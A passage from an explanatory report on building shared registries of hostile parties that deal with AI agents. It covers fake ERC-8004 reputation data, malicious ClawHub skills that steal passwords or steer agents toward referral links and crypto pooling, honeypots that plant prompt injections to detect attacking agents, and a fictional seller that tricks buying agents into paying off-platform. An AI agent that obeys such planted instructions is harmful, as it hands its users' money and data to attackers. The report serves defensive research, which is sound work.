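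Moore and Clayton thought the banks could get the take-down companies to share, since the banks paid them and would gain the most. Businesses that buy agents from several developers are in a similar position. They could require by contract that each developer pass confirmed reports to a common registry, with users' private details removed.

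## What do today's AI agent registries record, and how reliable are they?

Developers who agreed to pool their reports would need somewhere to put them. Several agent registries already exist, but most record who published an agent and what it can do, not how it has behaved.

### The main designs

*Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) compares five registry designs. These systems change quickly, so details from 2025 may be out of date.

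The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to tools, and its registry lists tool servers. To publish an entry, a developer logs in with a GitHub account. A developer who wants a name based on a domain, such as com.microsoft, must also add a text record to that domain's DNS settings, which requires control of the domain. The registry stores a description of each server but does not host or scan its code. The domain check would have stopped postmark-mcp's developer from using a name based on Postmark's domain, but not from adding the backdoor.

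Agent2Agent (A2A), a protocol from Google, lets operators describe their agents without a central list. An operator publishes an "agent card" at a standard address on its own website, listing the agent's skills and how clients can log in. The website's certificate shows that the card came from that domain, but the operator wrote everything on it.

The AGNTCY Agent Directory Service spreads its records over many servers. Each record describes an agent's skills, the models and data it depends on, and its costs. A record's address is a hash of its contents, so changing the record changes its address. A digital signature identifies the record's producer. A hostile-counterparty registry could use the same method to stop anyone from changing a report unnoticed.

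Microsoft Entra Agent ID is a directory where a company manages its agents and sets what each may access. The decentralised NANDA index contains "AgentFacts", which are signed claims about an agent's capabilities and permissions. A signature proves who made a claim but not that the claim is true.

The table adds ERC-8004, the blockchain standard for agents.

| Registry | What an entry contains | Who vouches for it |
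|---|---|---|
| MCP registry | Description and version of a tool server | A GitHub account, plus the domain's owner for domain-based names |
| A2A agent card | Skills, address and login methods | The agent's own operator |
| AGNTCY | Skills, dependencies and costs | The producer, through a signature |
| Entra Agent ID | A company's agents and their access rules | The company that manages the directory |
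| NANDA index | Signed claims about capabilities and permissions | Whoever signed each claim |
| ERC-8004 | Identity, feedback from clients and results of independent checks | The owner for identity, almost anyone for feedback |

Of the six, only ERC-8004 was designed to publish feedback from an agent's counterparties.

*AgentHub* (Pautsch, Läufer and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing agent directories also lack evidence that agents can do what they claim, and don't show whether an agent is still safe to use. Its prototype registry keeps a permanent log of each agent's status, such as active, deprecated or revoked, and its search takes that status into account by default. The paper leaves open who should have the authority to revoke an agent. Revoking one by mistake could disrupt other agents that depend on it. Thousands of software projects similarly broke when a developer removed a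 trivial package called left-pad from npm, the JavaScript package registry.

### How ERC-8004 works

A blockchain is a public database that many independent computers maintain, so no single company can delete an entry. ERC-8004 reached the main Ethereum network on 29 January 2026 and other blockchains within days. It has three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

Suppose that a company offers an agent that translates documents.

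1. *Identity:* the company registers the agent and receives a numbered token, which links to a registration file. The file describes the agent and lists the addresses where it accepts work. The registry also records a wallet for payments.
2. *Lookup:* a client's agent finds the entry, reads the file and checks the feedback from earlier clients.
3. *Reputation:* after the job, the client can submit a number and two labels that explain what the number measures, such as "uptime". It can also link to a file with proof of payment. The client can later mark its feedback as revoked but can't erase it, and anyone can post a response.
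4. *Validation:* an independent checker can record whether the translation passed a test. The checker might repeat the work with its own money at stake, or rely on a cryptographic proof or secure hardware.

The reputation registry rejects feedback from an agent's owner and authorised operators. Anyone else can submit feedback, even if they have never dealt with the agent.

The validation registry would provide the best evidence of an agent's work, but Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment of it on the main networks by 13 May 2026. Without it, clients have only the owner's description and the feedback.

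The token is transferable, so an owner can sell an agent's identity along with its feedback. A transfer resets only the payment wallet. A hostile party could therefore buy a good reputation.

### Registrations without agents

Xiong and colleagues collected every identity and reputation record on three blockchains, from the launch on each to 13 May 2026. They also retrieved the linked files and studied payments to the agents' wallets.

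| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents whose only feedback came from flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
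| Median cost of one feedback record | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

Most of the 173,473 registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 53% had no link to a registration file. On BNB Smart Chain, 79% had a valid file that declared no service, so a client had no way to hire the agent. The small percentages in the table may still overstate how many agents offered a working service, since they count every service an owner declared.

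Many entries were near copies. About 99,000 agents had a usable description, and 50 texts accounted for 77% of those descriptions. Ownership was also concentrated, with 1% of wallets holding 58.5% of the agents on Ethereum. Concentrated ownership isn't always suspicious. For example, an account associated with a platform called Nookplot received 6,975 identities on Base and passed 6,909 of them on to separate addresses.

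Anyone who judged the registry by its size would badly overestimate how many agents it describes.

### Feedback for a quarter of a cent

An agent that reads the feedback must first work out what the numbers mean, because ERC-8004 lets reviewers use any label and almost any number. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the scores ran from 4 to 86, because some reviewers rated out of 5 and others out of 100. On Base, 730 records labelled "revenues" had values above 100, so including them in an average would mix income with quality.

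The registry's own summary is a simple mean, which makes it easy to manipulate. If an agent has *n* ratings with a mean of *m*, an attacker can move the mean to any target *t* with a single rating of

(*n* + 1)*t* − *nm*

The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9. One rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its mean to zero.

A limit of 0 to 100 would prevent this attack, but the attacker could submit several ratings instead. To raise the mean to *t*, it would need

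*n*(*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

perfect scores, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 80 needs ten perfect scores to reach 90. Most agents had far fewer ratings, and the median agent on each blockchain needed only one. A competitor can use the same method in reverse. If an agent has four ratings of 90, a single zero lowers its mean to 72.

Between 98.7% and 100% of the feedback, depending on the blockchain, included neither proof of payment nor a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues also checked whether reviewers on Base might have paid for something without reporting it, by looking for the kind of transfer used in x402, a protocol through which agents pay for web services in digital dollars. Only 6.2% of the reviewers had made one during the study. Some of the others may have used free services or paid another way, but readers of the registry cannot distinguish them from people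 who had never dealt with the agent.

Many reviewers probably weren't independent either. Xiong and colleagues looked for Sybil identities, which one party creates to pose as many, by tracing the first money that each reviewer's wallet received. If they could trace several wallets to the same original funder, they flagged them as a coordinated group. This method flagged 59% to 91% of reviewers.

A shared funder doesn't prove fraud, because a company that sets up wallets for its customers could produce the same pattern. But the largest groups also moved through long lists of agents, giving the same few scores and labels, which looks much more like a program than many separate customers.

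Among agents that still had other feedback, removing the flagged feedback lowered the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but raised it by 9.1 on BNB Smart Chain and by 0.2 on Base. The larger effect was to leave most rated agents on BNB Smart Chain and Base with no feedback.

The attacks were cheap even compared with the small sums at stake. The median agent on Base had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of a feedback record there. Such small sums give thieves little incentive, and Xiong and colleagues didn't establish that manipulated scores had caused anyone to lose money. But a registry used to guide larger payments would attract more determined attackers.

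They recommend replacing the mean with a median or trimmed mean, limiting each reviewer's influence, and grouping wallets by funder. They would also require feedback to refer to a verifiable payment or task, and make influence more expensive as the stakes rise. Some services already calculate their own scores, but these protect only the people who use them.

Proof of payment would be less useful for a registry of hostile parties, because it shows that a buyer dealt with a seller but not that the buyer's complaint is true. A dishonest competitor could make a 10-cent purchase and then file a false report. And an agent that obeys an instruction planted on a web page may have no payment to show.

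### Half a million records by September

In an updated version of their 2025 survey, *Web3 × AI Agents*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues counted 530,266 ERC-8004 registrations on 16 blockchains up to 1 September 2026. They also counted 505,567 feedback records, which came from only 21,872 addresses. Like Xiong and colleagues, they measured only the identity and reputation registries, because only those two had activity to measure.

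Growth was uneven across blockchains. On BNB Smart Chain, registrations had more than tripled since May, to 324,450, while feedback had risen by less than 1%, to 29,626 records from 108 addresses. On Base, feedback had grown to about 460,000 records, nearly four times the number in May. A single address had written all the feedback on Gnosis, a smaller blockchain.

Shen and colleagues found two patterns of inflated registration. On BNB Smart Chain, nearly every address had registered one or two agents, as they would expect from people creating wallets to collect free tokens. On Avalanche, 54 addresses had registered an average of 33.5 agents each. A limit on registrations per address would restrict the Avalanche group but hardly affect the one on BNB Smart Chain.

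There was also little business to review. Agents and others had made 432,913 payments through one x402 payment system on Base, worth a total of $130,171, with a median of about a tenth of a cent. Roughly 80% of the money moved on a single day, when wallets were repeatedly splitting and forwarding the same funds. Monthly payments peaked at 240,098 in March and had fallen to 1,098 by August 2026. Other payment systems may have been busier, but nothing in this one's payment record suggests that real customers wrote half a million reviews.

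### Malicious skills on ClawHub

A marketplace can record conduct by examining what it distributes, without asking customers for ratings. OpenClaw is an AI agent that people can extend with "skills", packages of written instructions that often include code. Anyone can publish a skill on its marketplace, ClawHub. Once installed, a skill can use whatever the agent can, including files, passwords and logged-in accounts.

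In early 2026 the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills then on ClawHub. Koi's *ClawHavoc 341 malicious clawedbot skills found by the bot they were targeting* (2026) reports that 341 were malicious, and that 335 of these appeared to come from a single campaign. Koi wrote its account in the voice of an OpenClaw agent, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

The campaign's skills posed as cryptocurrency tools, video downloaders and the like. Their instructions said users first had to install another program. On Windows, this came in a password-protected file, which automated scanners can't open. On a Mac, users had to paste a command into their terminal that downloaded a program to steal passwords, browser data and cryptocurrency wallets. Because almost all the skills used the same trick, an auditor who recognised one could search for the rest.

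Two others were better hidden. They provided a working search tool for a prediction market, but one line, about 180 lines into the code, gave the attacker control of the computer. That line ran only when somebody used the search, so a reviewer who checked only the installation steps would have missed it.

Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal. It also created Clawdex, a database that an agent can use to check skills before or after installing them. Clawdex is close to a hostile-counterparty registry, but it covers only one marketplace, and one company decides what it lists. An agent can reach it by installing a skill from ClawHub, which is awkward because by 16 February Koi had found malicious skills that posed as security scanners.

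By then ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi had identified 824 of them, almost 8%, as malicious. Such a high share makes accurate listing easier. In the earlier example, where one party in a thousand was hostile, 62% of a registry's entries were innocent. With the same error rates and ClawHub's share of malicious skills, only about 2% of entries would be innocent.

### What the scanners missed

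The Hacker News' *Malicious ClawHub Skills* (2026) reported that ClawHub began checking skills with VirusTotal, a file-scanning service, in February 2026. According to OpenClaw, ClawHub packs each skill into a file in a standard way, so that identical contents always produce the same hash, and looks up the hash on VirusTotal. If VirusTotal has no analysis of that file, ClawHub uploads it, and a language model examines what the instructions and code do. ClawHub approves skills with a benign verdict, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks downloads of malicious ones. It rescans skills daily. Publishers who disagree with a verdict can email OpenClaw for a review.

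OpenClaw warned from the start that this wouldn't catch everything. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, looked for malicious skills between February and May 2026 and found five that ClawHub hadn't blocked. Two of them used the same kind of fake requirement as the earlier campaign to install programs that steal data from Macs.

A third, called omnicogg, hid its malicious command at the start of a text file and followed it with 22 megabytes of padding, which made the file too large for many scanners to check. Another security company had disclosed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, at least six weeks later. Its malware came from a server whose address Koi had published in February, but sharing such an indicator does little if the recipient's scanner skips the file that contains it.

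The remaining two skills exploited agents without installing ordinary malware. One, money-radar, posed as an adviser on banks and brokers. Before the agent answered any question, the skill made it fetch a list of about 60 financial products from the publisher's website, with instructions to always use the publisher's referral links. The publisher could change the recommendations without altering the skill, so the skill's hash would stay the same and a daily scan of the package would find nothing new. The other, letssendit, had agents pool their users' cryptocurrency to launch a token, which the skill's operator could buy first at the lowest price.

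OpenClaw banned the accounts and deleted all five skills after Unit 42 reported them. We can't estimate what share of the threat ClawHub was catching, because Unit 42 doesn't say how many skills it examined or how many ClawHub had blocked. Palo Alto Networks also sells protection against such skills, so it has a reason to publicise failures. Still, these cases show that a recommendation can be harmful even when a skill contains no malware, and a registry that relied on virus scanners would miss that kind of harm.

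### Three scanners, few agreements

ClawHub now uses a process called ClawScan, which weighs the results of several scanners and other information before reaching a verdict. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) compared three scanners' results for 67,453 skills: VirusTotal; a set of fixed rules for suspicious code; and NVIDIA's SkillSpector, which looks for risks specific to agents, such as a skill whose behaviour doesn't match its stated purpose.

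All three scanners flagged the same skill in only 468 cases, or 0.69% of the total. Of the skills that at least one scanner flagged, 81.9% were flagged by just one. No two scanners agreed on more than 10.4% of the skills that either had flagged.

Part of the disagreement arises because the study counted a failed scan or missing result as if the scanner hadn't flagged the skill. The scanners also look for different things. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenClaw had expected much more overlap, and that a SkillSpector warning can't block a skill by itself. A rule that required all three scanners to agree would exclude almost everything they found, as it would with blocklists that barely overlap.

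The study doesn't establish how many flagged skills were really malicious, but other researchers can investigate because OpenClaw has published the scan results as a free dataset. Each skill's page on ClawHub also shows its results, with a link to the full VirusTotal report. Attackers can use the published results to learn which version of a skill gets past each scanner. But an innocent publisher can also use them to discover and contest a mistaken flag, which a shop on a secret list would have no way to do.

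ClawHub has continued to add scanners, and OpenClaw later announced the addition of one from the Chinese technology company Tencent. Each new scanner could widen coverage but also add false alarms that someone has to resolve.

### Decoys for hostile agents

Scanning works for software that an attacker has to upload, but it is less useful against an agent that attacks from outside, because the defender never gets a copy to examine. The equivalent of a spam trap for such agents is an agent honeypot, a decoy computer system designed to attract them, and any contact with either is suspicious.

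An AI agent is hard to tell from a person or an ordinary program. Mittelsteadt and colleagues describe how Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, detected hostile agents with a fake server that appears to accept remote logins. The server's replies contained prompt injections, which are hidden instructions, in this case to run an unusual command. A simple program can't understand the instructions, and a human attacker is unlikely to follow them, but an agent might. Palisade also measured response times, because an agent replies much faster than a person can type.

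By early 2026 the server had received over 21 million connection attempts. Palisade identified 14 visitors as possible AI agents, and both tests confirmed three of them. The server attracted mostly indiscriminate scanning of low-value targets, and it could detect only agents that worked without human help. An agent that slowed its replies or ignored the instructions would also go unconfirmed. The count may be out of date too, because in April 2026 two new models each completed a simulated 32-step network break-in without human help.

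A decoy has to look valuable enough to attack without looking too easy. Agents could learn to check for signs of a trap. But in one large experiment cited by Mittelsteadt and colleagues, all 120 professional testers spent time on decoys, including those warned that decoys were present. Decoys cost anywhere from a few thousand dollars to millions.

Attackers can also exploit decoys, or honeypots, to get innocent parties listed. In one case they fed a honeypot the domains of legitimate security companies, and other operators then blocked those domains. A registry that automatically listed everything its decoys encountered would be open to the same attack.

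These honeypots catch agents that break into computers. To catch a dishonest seller, a registry would need a decoy agent that poses as a customer. Writing to a spam trap is itself evidence of wrongdoing, but answering a customer's enquiry is normal for a seller, so the decoy would have to keep negotiating until the seller lied or tried to take over the agent. To prove that the seller lied about a product, the registry might have to buy it.

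A closer match to the spam trap would be an agent with a public address and no real business. Unsolicited offers to it would at least be suspicious, and one with hidden instructions would be strong evidence of hostility. Decoy agents could also visit web pages to look for planted instructions, or install new skills on an isolated computer and record where the skills send data.

### What operators already share

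VirusTotal is the closest of these systems to a shared hostile-counterparty registry, because many companies both contribute to it and consult it. It has also started to cover software made for agents. *Knostic's AgentMesh Joins VirusTotal's Crowdsourced AI Program* (Goldberg, 2026) announced that the security company Knostic would rate every MCP tool server submitted as benign, suspicious or malicious. Knostic checks for planted instructions, misleading names and attempts to steal passwords. The announcement gives no figures on accuracy or coverage.

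A service built around files, domains and web addresses is poorly suited to flagging a seller who invents a rival buyer, because the seller may use an ordinary marketplace account, with no malicious software and no domain of its own. ERC-8004 could in principle hold a complaint about such a seller, and some reviewers on Base already use labels such as "counterparty" and "contractrisk". But a client can't rely on those records as long as feedback costs a fraction of a cent and needs no evidence.

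Security companies also exchange findings privately. Unit 42 sent its results on the five ClawHub skills to the other members of the Cyber Threat Alliance so that they could protect their own customers from the skills. In May 2026, the exchange that Mittelsteadt and colleagues want AI companies to set up and the government's AI-ISAC were both still proposals.

As of December 2026, it is unclear whether any group of agent operators shares a working list of hostile websites, sellers and agents. Companies could be sharing one privately, as ISAC members do with much of their data. Such a list might protect the companies that share it well, but a small developer couldn't consult it.

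## What should a registry entry name, if a hostile agent can return under a new name?

Whoever sets up a shared list of hostile parties has to decide what each entry should name, such as a dishonest seller's session, IP address, wallet, domain or bank account. An entry stops protecting agents once the seller replaces the thing it names, which may take only a minute. Honest businesses will also lose customers if the entry names something they share with the seller.

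### What is hardest to replace

The security specialist David Bianco ranked the signs that companies use to detect intruders in *The Pyramid of Pain* (2013). The pain is the trouble an attacker has in replacing something that defenders have learned to block. From least to most painful, the levels are:

1. *File hashes.* Changing a single bit of a file produces a completely different hash.
2. *IP addresses.* An attacker who uses a proxy service may change address without even noticing.
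3. *Domain names.* The attacker has to register, pay for and host a new one, and it may take a day or two to become visible across the internet.
4. *Artifacts.* These are distinctive traces, such as a misplaced space in the name that a program gives when it visits a website. The attacker has to work out what gave the program away and fix it.
5. *Tools.* The attacker has to find or write a different program and learn to use it.
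6. *Tactics, techniques and procedures.* These are the attacker's methods, and replacing them means learning to work differently.

Bianco thought defenders concentrated on the wrong levels. In February 2013 the security company Mandiant published a report on a hacking group, with a long list of the group's domains and technical details of more than 40 of its tools. Most of the discussion Bianco saw was about the domains. Public STIX data later showed a similar pattern, consisting mostly of file hashes and URLs.

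The ranking is based on a practitioner's judgement rather than measurements, but a center at the research organisation MITRE used it to develop a detection method, released in 2023. *Summiting the Pyramid* (Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke, 2024) describes the method.

The table applies the same idea to parties that deal with AI agents, and adds the harm to others.

| Identifier | What replacing it takes | Who else a listing can harm |
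|---|---|---|
| Session | Reconnecting | Almost nobody, because the entry soon matches nothing |
| IP address | A proxy or a new connection | Everyone who shares the address, and its next holder |
| Key or wallet | Seconds, plus a few cents to register it | Someone who later buys the identity, or customers of a service that pools their money in one wallet |
| Domain | A few dollars and perhaps a day | The owner of a hacked site, or every seller on a marketplace |
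| Payment account | A new account, often with an identity check | The owner of a stolen account, or a relative who shares it |
| Verified operator | A new company, or a person willing to act as a front | The operator's honest staff and its other products |
| Pattern of behaviour | A new way to make money from agents | Honest parties who do something similar |

Listing an identifier that is harder to replace doesn't always do less harm to others. IP addresses are a poor choice because they are easy to change and widely shared. A wallet is nearly as easy to change but usually belongs to one party, so listing it does little good and little harm. Xiong and colleagues found that a single Ethereum transaction registered 182 agent identities, and that transactions registering several at once accounted for 48% of all the agents on that blockchain.

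Behaviour is at the top of Bianco's ranking because people take a long time to learn new methods. A language model can rewrite a sales pitch in seconds, so an entry that describes the wording of a trick may be out of date as quickly as one that names a domain. The step that makes the trick profitable is harder to change. A thief who gets agents to pay outside a marketplace can word the request in many ways but still has to ask for the outside payment, so the entry should describe that request. For now, descriptions of wording would also catch many attacks, because attackers on the open web reuse templates heavily.

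However, a description of behaviour doesn't identify anybody. An honest seller whose payment page has really failed may also ask a buyer to pay another way. A match with a listed behaviour is a good reason to stop and check, but it is weaker evidence against a seller than a listing of that seller's account.

One entry can name several identifiers. If it names a seller's account, wallet and domain, the seller has to replace all three to avoid a match. Grouping identifiers also makes mistakes more harmful, because if an investigator wrongly links an honest shop's domain to a thief's wallet, the registry will attribute the thief's record to the shop.

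### The price that newcomers pay

When anyone can easily take a new name, people have reason to distrust newcomers. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, quote a newspaper report about a woman who invented an eating disorder to get sympathy in an online support group. After the group found out and banished her, she told new stories in other groups. In a second case, a girl deceived a group for parents of premature babies, so its members began to verify one another's stories, and their suspicion put off some newcomers.

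Their model pairs players at random in every round. If both are honest, each gains 1. A player who cheats an honest partner gains 2, and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither gains anything. After each round, some players leave for good and new players replace them.

When names are permanent, almost everyone stays honest if players follow a simple rule, which is to cheat anyone who broke the rule in the previous round and treat everybody else fairly. The rule fails if players can change names freely, because a player can cheat, take a new name and be treated fairly as a newcomer.

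Players could instead agree that everyone will stop cooperating as soon as anyone cheats. This deters cheating in theory, but one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is for newcomers to "pay their dues". In their first round they play honestly while established players are allowed to cheat them some of the time. Anyone who cheats and takes a new name has to pay the dues again, which cancels the gain. If a share *α* of the players leaves after each round, the dues reduce the average gain per round from 1 to about

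1 − *α*/(2 − *α*)

If a tenth of the players leave each round, the average is 0.947, a loss of about 5%. Players last ten rounds on average, so each loses about half a point in total. Newcomers lose points at first and recover some of them later by taking dues from others.

Friedman and Resnick prove that when there are many players, names are free and people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement does significantly better than one in which newcomers accept poor treatment until they earn a reputation. An arrangement is stable if nobody can gain by breaking its rules alone. A cleverer scoring system can't remove the burden on newcomers, because it can't distinguish an honest newcomer from a cheat with a new name. This holds even though the model assumes a complete and accurate public history of every name, which no real blocklist has.

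Dues can be milder than being cheated. When Friedman and Resnick were writing, eBay sellers might wait for a new buyer's cheque to clear before shipping, but ship to established buyers at once. Among traders of Magic cards, the newcomer sent a card first and risked getting nothing back. A shopping agent could similarly ask a new seller to deliver before being paid.

### When does a listing deter?

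A cheat who can return has to compare the profit from one name with the cost of losing it. Let *E* be what an identity earns by cheating before agents start to refuse it, *R* the re-entry cost, and *L* the value of the reputation it loses. A listing deters only if

*R* + *L* > *E*

Take a seller who steals $20 from each agent and has no reputation to lose, so *L* is zero. In one market, the seller needs only a new wallet to return, which costs 10 cents including registration. In the other, each seller must deposit a $500 bond and loses the bond if the registry lists that seller.

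| Victims before agents refuse the seller | Money stolen (*E*) | Profit after replacing a 10-cent wallet | Profit after forfeiting a $500 bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $100 | $99.90 | −$400 |
| 25 | $500 | $499.90 | $0 |
| 100 | $2,000 | $1,999.90 | $1,500 |
| 1,000 | $20,000 | $19,999.90 | $19,500 |

Listing a wallet doesn't deter the seller, since one successful theft pays for 200 new wallets. A few false reviews to make each new name look respectable would add only cents to the cost. The listing still protects agents that check it, but the seller just switches to a new wallet.

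The bond works only if the registry lists the seller before the 25th victim. At the 1% reporting rate used earlier, the first report usually comes too late, and theft remains profitable. With automatic reporting, the registry would usually have time to check the first report before the seller breaks even. But a seller who defrauds 1,000 agents at once has taken $20,000 by the time the first report arrives, and no reasonable bond would cover that.

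The operator must hold the bond for longer than it takes to list a seller, or the seller could withdraw it first. Somebody also has to decide when a seller forfeits it. Friedman and Resnick note that with an ordinary entry fee, no authority has to judge anyone's conduct. However, honest sellers lose the fee as well.

Either payment is hardest on people with the least money. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a dollar matters a hundred times as much to poor players as to wealthy ones, so a fee high enough to deter the wealthy from cheating keeps the poor out. A $500 bond could likewise exclude an honest one-person shop while a criminal group treats it as a business expense.

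Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single name that they can't replace. A trusted body checks the applicant's real identity and certifies one pseudonym for each "arena", such as a marketplace. A cryptographic method called a blind signature lets it do this without seeing the pseudonym. In their analogy, the applicant seals a letter containing the pseudonym in an envelope with a sheet of carbon paper. The official signs the outside, and the carbon paper copies the signature onto the letter. Other traders can then verify the certificate, but nobody can connect it to a real name.

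A ban would then last, at least until the cheat borrowed or bought someone else's identity. For AI agents, the certificate should belong to the operator, since one person may run thousands of agents. If one pseudonym covers every marketplace, a listing follows the seller everywhere, but so does the rest of the seller's record. Friedman and Resnick give the example of a merchant who sells both sex toys and children's toys and would rather keep the two businesses separate.

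### Why a good reputation can make cheating more tempting

An established seller has a reputation to lose, which should make *L* large. But that reputation also attracts more money that the seller could steal, which raises *E*. Gatta and colleagues work out which effect is stronger.

In the paper's model, an agent sells a service and decides in each period whether to stay honest or cheat. If it stays honest, it keeps a fee of 6% of the money its customers entrust to it. If it cheats, it takes 70% of that money, pays a re-entry cost and starts again with almost no reputation. These are the paper's main illustrative values. If the best possible reputation attracts, say, $1,000 per period, the re-entry cost is $50.

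The agent also prefers money now to money later. If it values a dollar received next period at 90 cents now, a dollar in every period from now on is worth 1/(1 − 0.9), or $10. The table uses the paper's formula for reputations that change very slowly.

| Money entrusted per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating once and restarting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 | $180 | $165 | Stay honest |
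| $446 | $268 | $268 | Equal |
| $1,000 | $600 | $655 | Cheat |

At $1,000, for example, the agent earns $60 per period by staying honest, a stream worth $600. If it cheats, it gets $700, less the $50 re-entry cost, plus about $5 from honest business under the new name, for a total of about $655. The agent therefore behaves well while it is small and cheats once it becomes popular, much like the publisher of postmark-mcp.

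The result depends heavily on the agent's patience. If the agent values the next period's dollar at 95 cents instead of 90, honesty at $1,000 is worth $1,200 and cheating is never profitable. Gatta and colleagues suggest that this value should be closer to a full dollar where customers arrive more often. They haven't estimated this value or the share that an agent can steal from real market data. The model shows that reputation can fail in this way but not how often it does.

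They also test a stake, a deposit that grows with the amount of money the agent handles. Suppose the agent must stake 10% of that amount, and tying up this money costs 3% of the stake per period. When the agent handles $1,000, honesty is now worth $570 and cheating $555, so the agent stays honest. Unlike a fixed $500 bond, the stake rises as the potential gain from cheating rises. But it also makes honest business less profitable, and in the model honest agents respond by putting less effort into quality. Gatta and colleagues therefore recommend the smallest stake that prevents cheating.

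The model assumes that cheating always damages the agent's reputation, but an agent that steals without anyone noticing keeps its reputation and can steal again. The model also leaves out mistaken feedback, fake reviews and agents that run several identities at once, all of which existing registries have to deal with.

An agent that can keep its name may lose too little to be deterred from theft, even when the theft is visible. In the paper's numerical results, cheating was profitable in fewer situations when the agent had to start again from nothing than when it continued under its old name with a lower score. A registry should therefore list the account that holds a seller's good ratings, even if the seller can open another in minutes, because the new account will have no ratings.

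### Limiting what strangers can take

Agents can easily take new names, so *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) limits the total amount of money those names can put at risk. Its system records on a blockchain how much money each agent trusts others with. If A trusts B with $10 and B trusts C with $10, A may pay C up to $10. The payment goes directly from A to C, but the system reserves the same amount on each link between them, A to B and B to C, until A reports how the deal went.

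If A is satisfied, the system releases the reservation and adds a direct link from A to C worth the amount of the payment. If A complains, the reserved trust disappears permanently.

Suppose that honest agents' links to a criminal group add up to $20. The group can create 10,000 sellers who trust one another for millions, but every payment from an honest agent has to cross the links worth $20 in total, so no more than $20 can be at risk at any one time. In the paper's tests, the amount at risk stayed at the limit as the number of fake identities rose to 10,000. Under two simpler policies, which added up positive feedback, the amount grew in proportion to the number of identities. This result follows from the design, so the tests show that the prototype works as intended, not how real criminals would respond to it.

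A new seller gets its first link by paying a nonrefundable fee to join. A $20 fee buys a $20 link from a "TrustRoot", an agent that the system trusts from the start. A thief who pays $20 to join and steals $20 gains nothing, because the cost of re-entry always equals what a new seller can steal.

The protection weakens as the seller gains customers. If ten buyers each make a satisfactory $20 purchase, their new links add $200, so a seller that paid $20 to join now puts up to $220 at risk. A seller that exploits this is the patient cheat in Gatta and colleagues' model.

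Zhang and colleagues assume that the TrustRoots are honest, that the blockchain is secure and that honest buyers report on each purchase before a deadline. The last assumption is the most doubtful, because many attacks on agents are designed to leave no visible sign. If a buyer doesn't notice a fraud in time, the system treats the deal as neutral and restores the trust, and the seller can steal another $20. They acknowledge that their limit caps the losses possible at one moment, not the total over time.

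Hostile buyers can also complain about good service, which can destroy the trust that honest agents have placed in one another. They first have to earn some trust by paying honest sellers, and the system limits how much trust each dollar they spend can destroy. The limit is $9 when chains have at most ten links. A buyer can also repeatedly reserve trust and leave it locked until the deadline.

This security also blocks many payments between honest strangers. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants and 1,628 links from Ethereum transactions made between January and August 2026, then tried 100 random payments of about $12 or less. The system allowed between 13% and 50% of them, depending on the number and length of the chains a payment could use. Another 44% of the payments would have failed under any setting, because there wasn't enough trust between the two parties. In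 an artificial network with 8,192 participants and many more links, the system allowed up to 100%. The design would therefore work better in a busy market than in a new one.

A simple payment costs 4 to 21 cents to process. That is acceptable for a $20 purchase but exceeds the value of most of the x402 payments described earlier.

### A sample entry

Suppose that TonerBarn, a fictional seller of printer supplies, tells buying agents that the marketplace's checkout has failed and that they must pay into its own wallet. Agents that comply receive nothing. An entry could look like this:

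```json
{
  "type": "hostile-counterparty",
  "id": "hostile-counterparty--8d2f6b14-0c7e-4a39-b5d1-e94c3a7f2068",
  "created_by_ref": "identity--27e9c0a5-41bd-4f68-9e03-6ab8d15f7c42",
  "created": "2026-11-20T10:00:00Z",
  "modified": "2026-12-02T15:30:00Z",
  "status": "active",
  "identifiers": [
    { "kind": "seller-account", "value": "market.example/tonerbarn" },
    { "kind": "wallet", "value": "wallet-7Q4X" },
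    { "kind": "domain", "value": "tonerbarn.example" }
  ],
  "behaviour": "false-checkout-failure-to-redirect-payment",
  "evidence": [
    { "kind": "signed-transcript", "sha256": "41c7...e09a" },
    { "kind": "payment-record", "sha256": "b85d...7f13" },
    { "kind": "marketplace-checkout-log", "sha256": "0e62...c4d8" }
  ],
  "confidence": 85,
  "sightings": {
    "count": 7,
    "independent_reporters": 4,
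    "first_seen": "2026-11-19T08:10:00Z",
    "last_seen": "2026-12-02T14:55:00Z"
  },
  "valid_until": "2027-01-01T14:55:00Z"
}
```

Several of the entry's fields come from STIX. The entry lists identifiers that only TonerBarn uses and leaves out TonerBarn's IP address, which belongs to a hosting company with many other customers.

The entry records the behaviour as a code from a fixed list, which gives agents less information than a free description would but leaves no room for hidden instructions.

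The evidence has three parts because none is sufficient alone. The transcript, signed by the marketplace, proves what TonerBarn claimed. The payment record shows that an agent paid into the wallet. The checkout log shows that the checkout was working at the time, so the claim was false. The entry contains only hashes of these documents, which keeps the buyers' conversations private but lets an investigator confirm that nobody has altered the originals.

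The seven sightings came from four unconnected reporters. The entry expires 30 days after the latest sighting, and a new sighting or a decoy purchase would extend it.

The `status` field is based on the status log that Pautsch and colleagues propose for agents. They want each change to include a date and a reason, and to reach all copies of a registry within a fixed time. If TonerBarn won an appeal, the operator would set the status to "revoked" and give the reason, and agents using a downloaded copy would soon stop refusing TonerBarn.

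### Refuse, ask or cap

Suppose that TonerBarn reopens as InkField, with a new account and a new domain. An agent with instructions to buy toner finds its offer of $45. The agent's developer has set three rules:

- Refuse to deal with a party if one of its own identifiers matches an entry with a confidence of at least 70 and two or more independent reporters.
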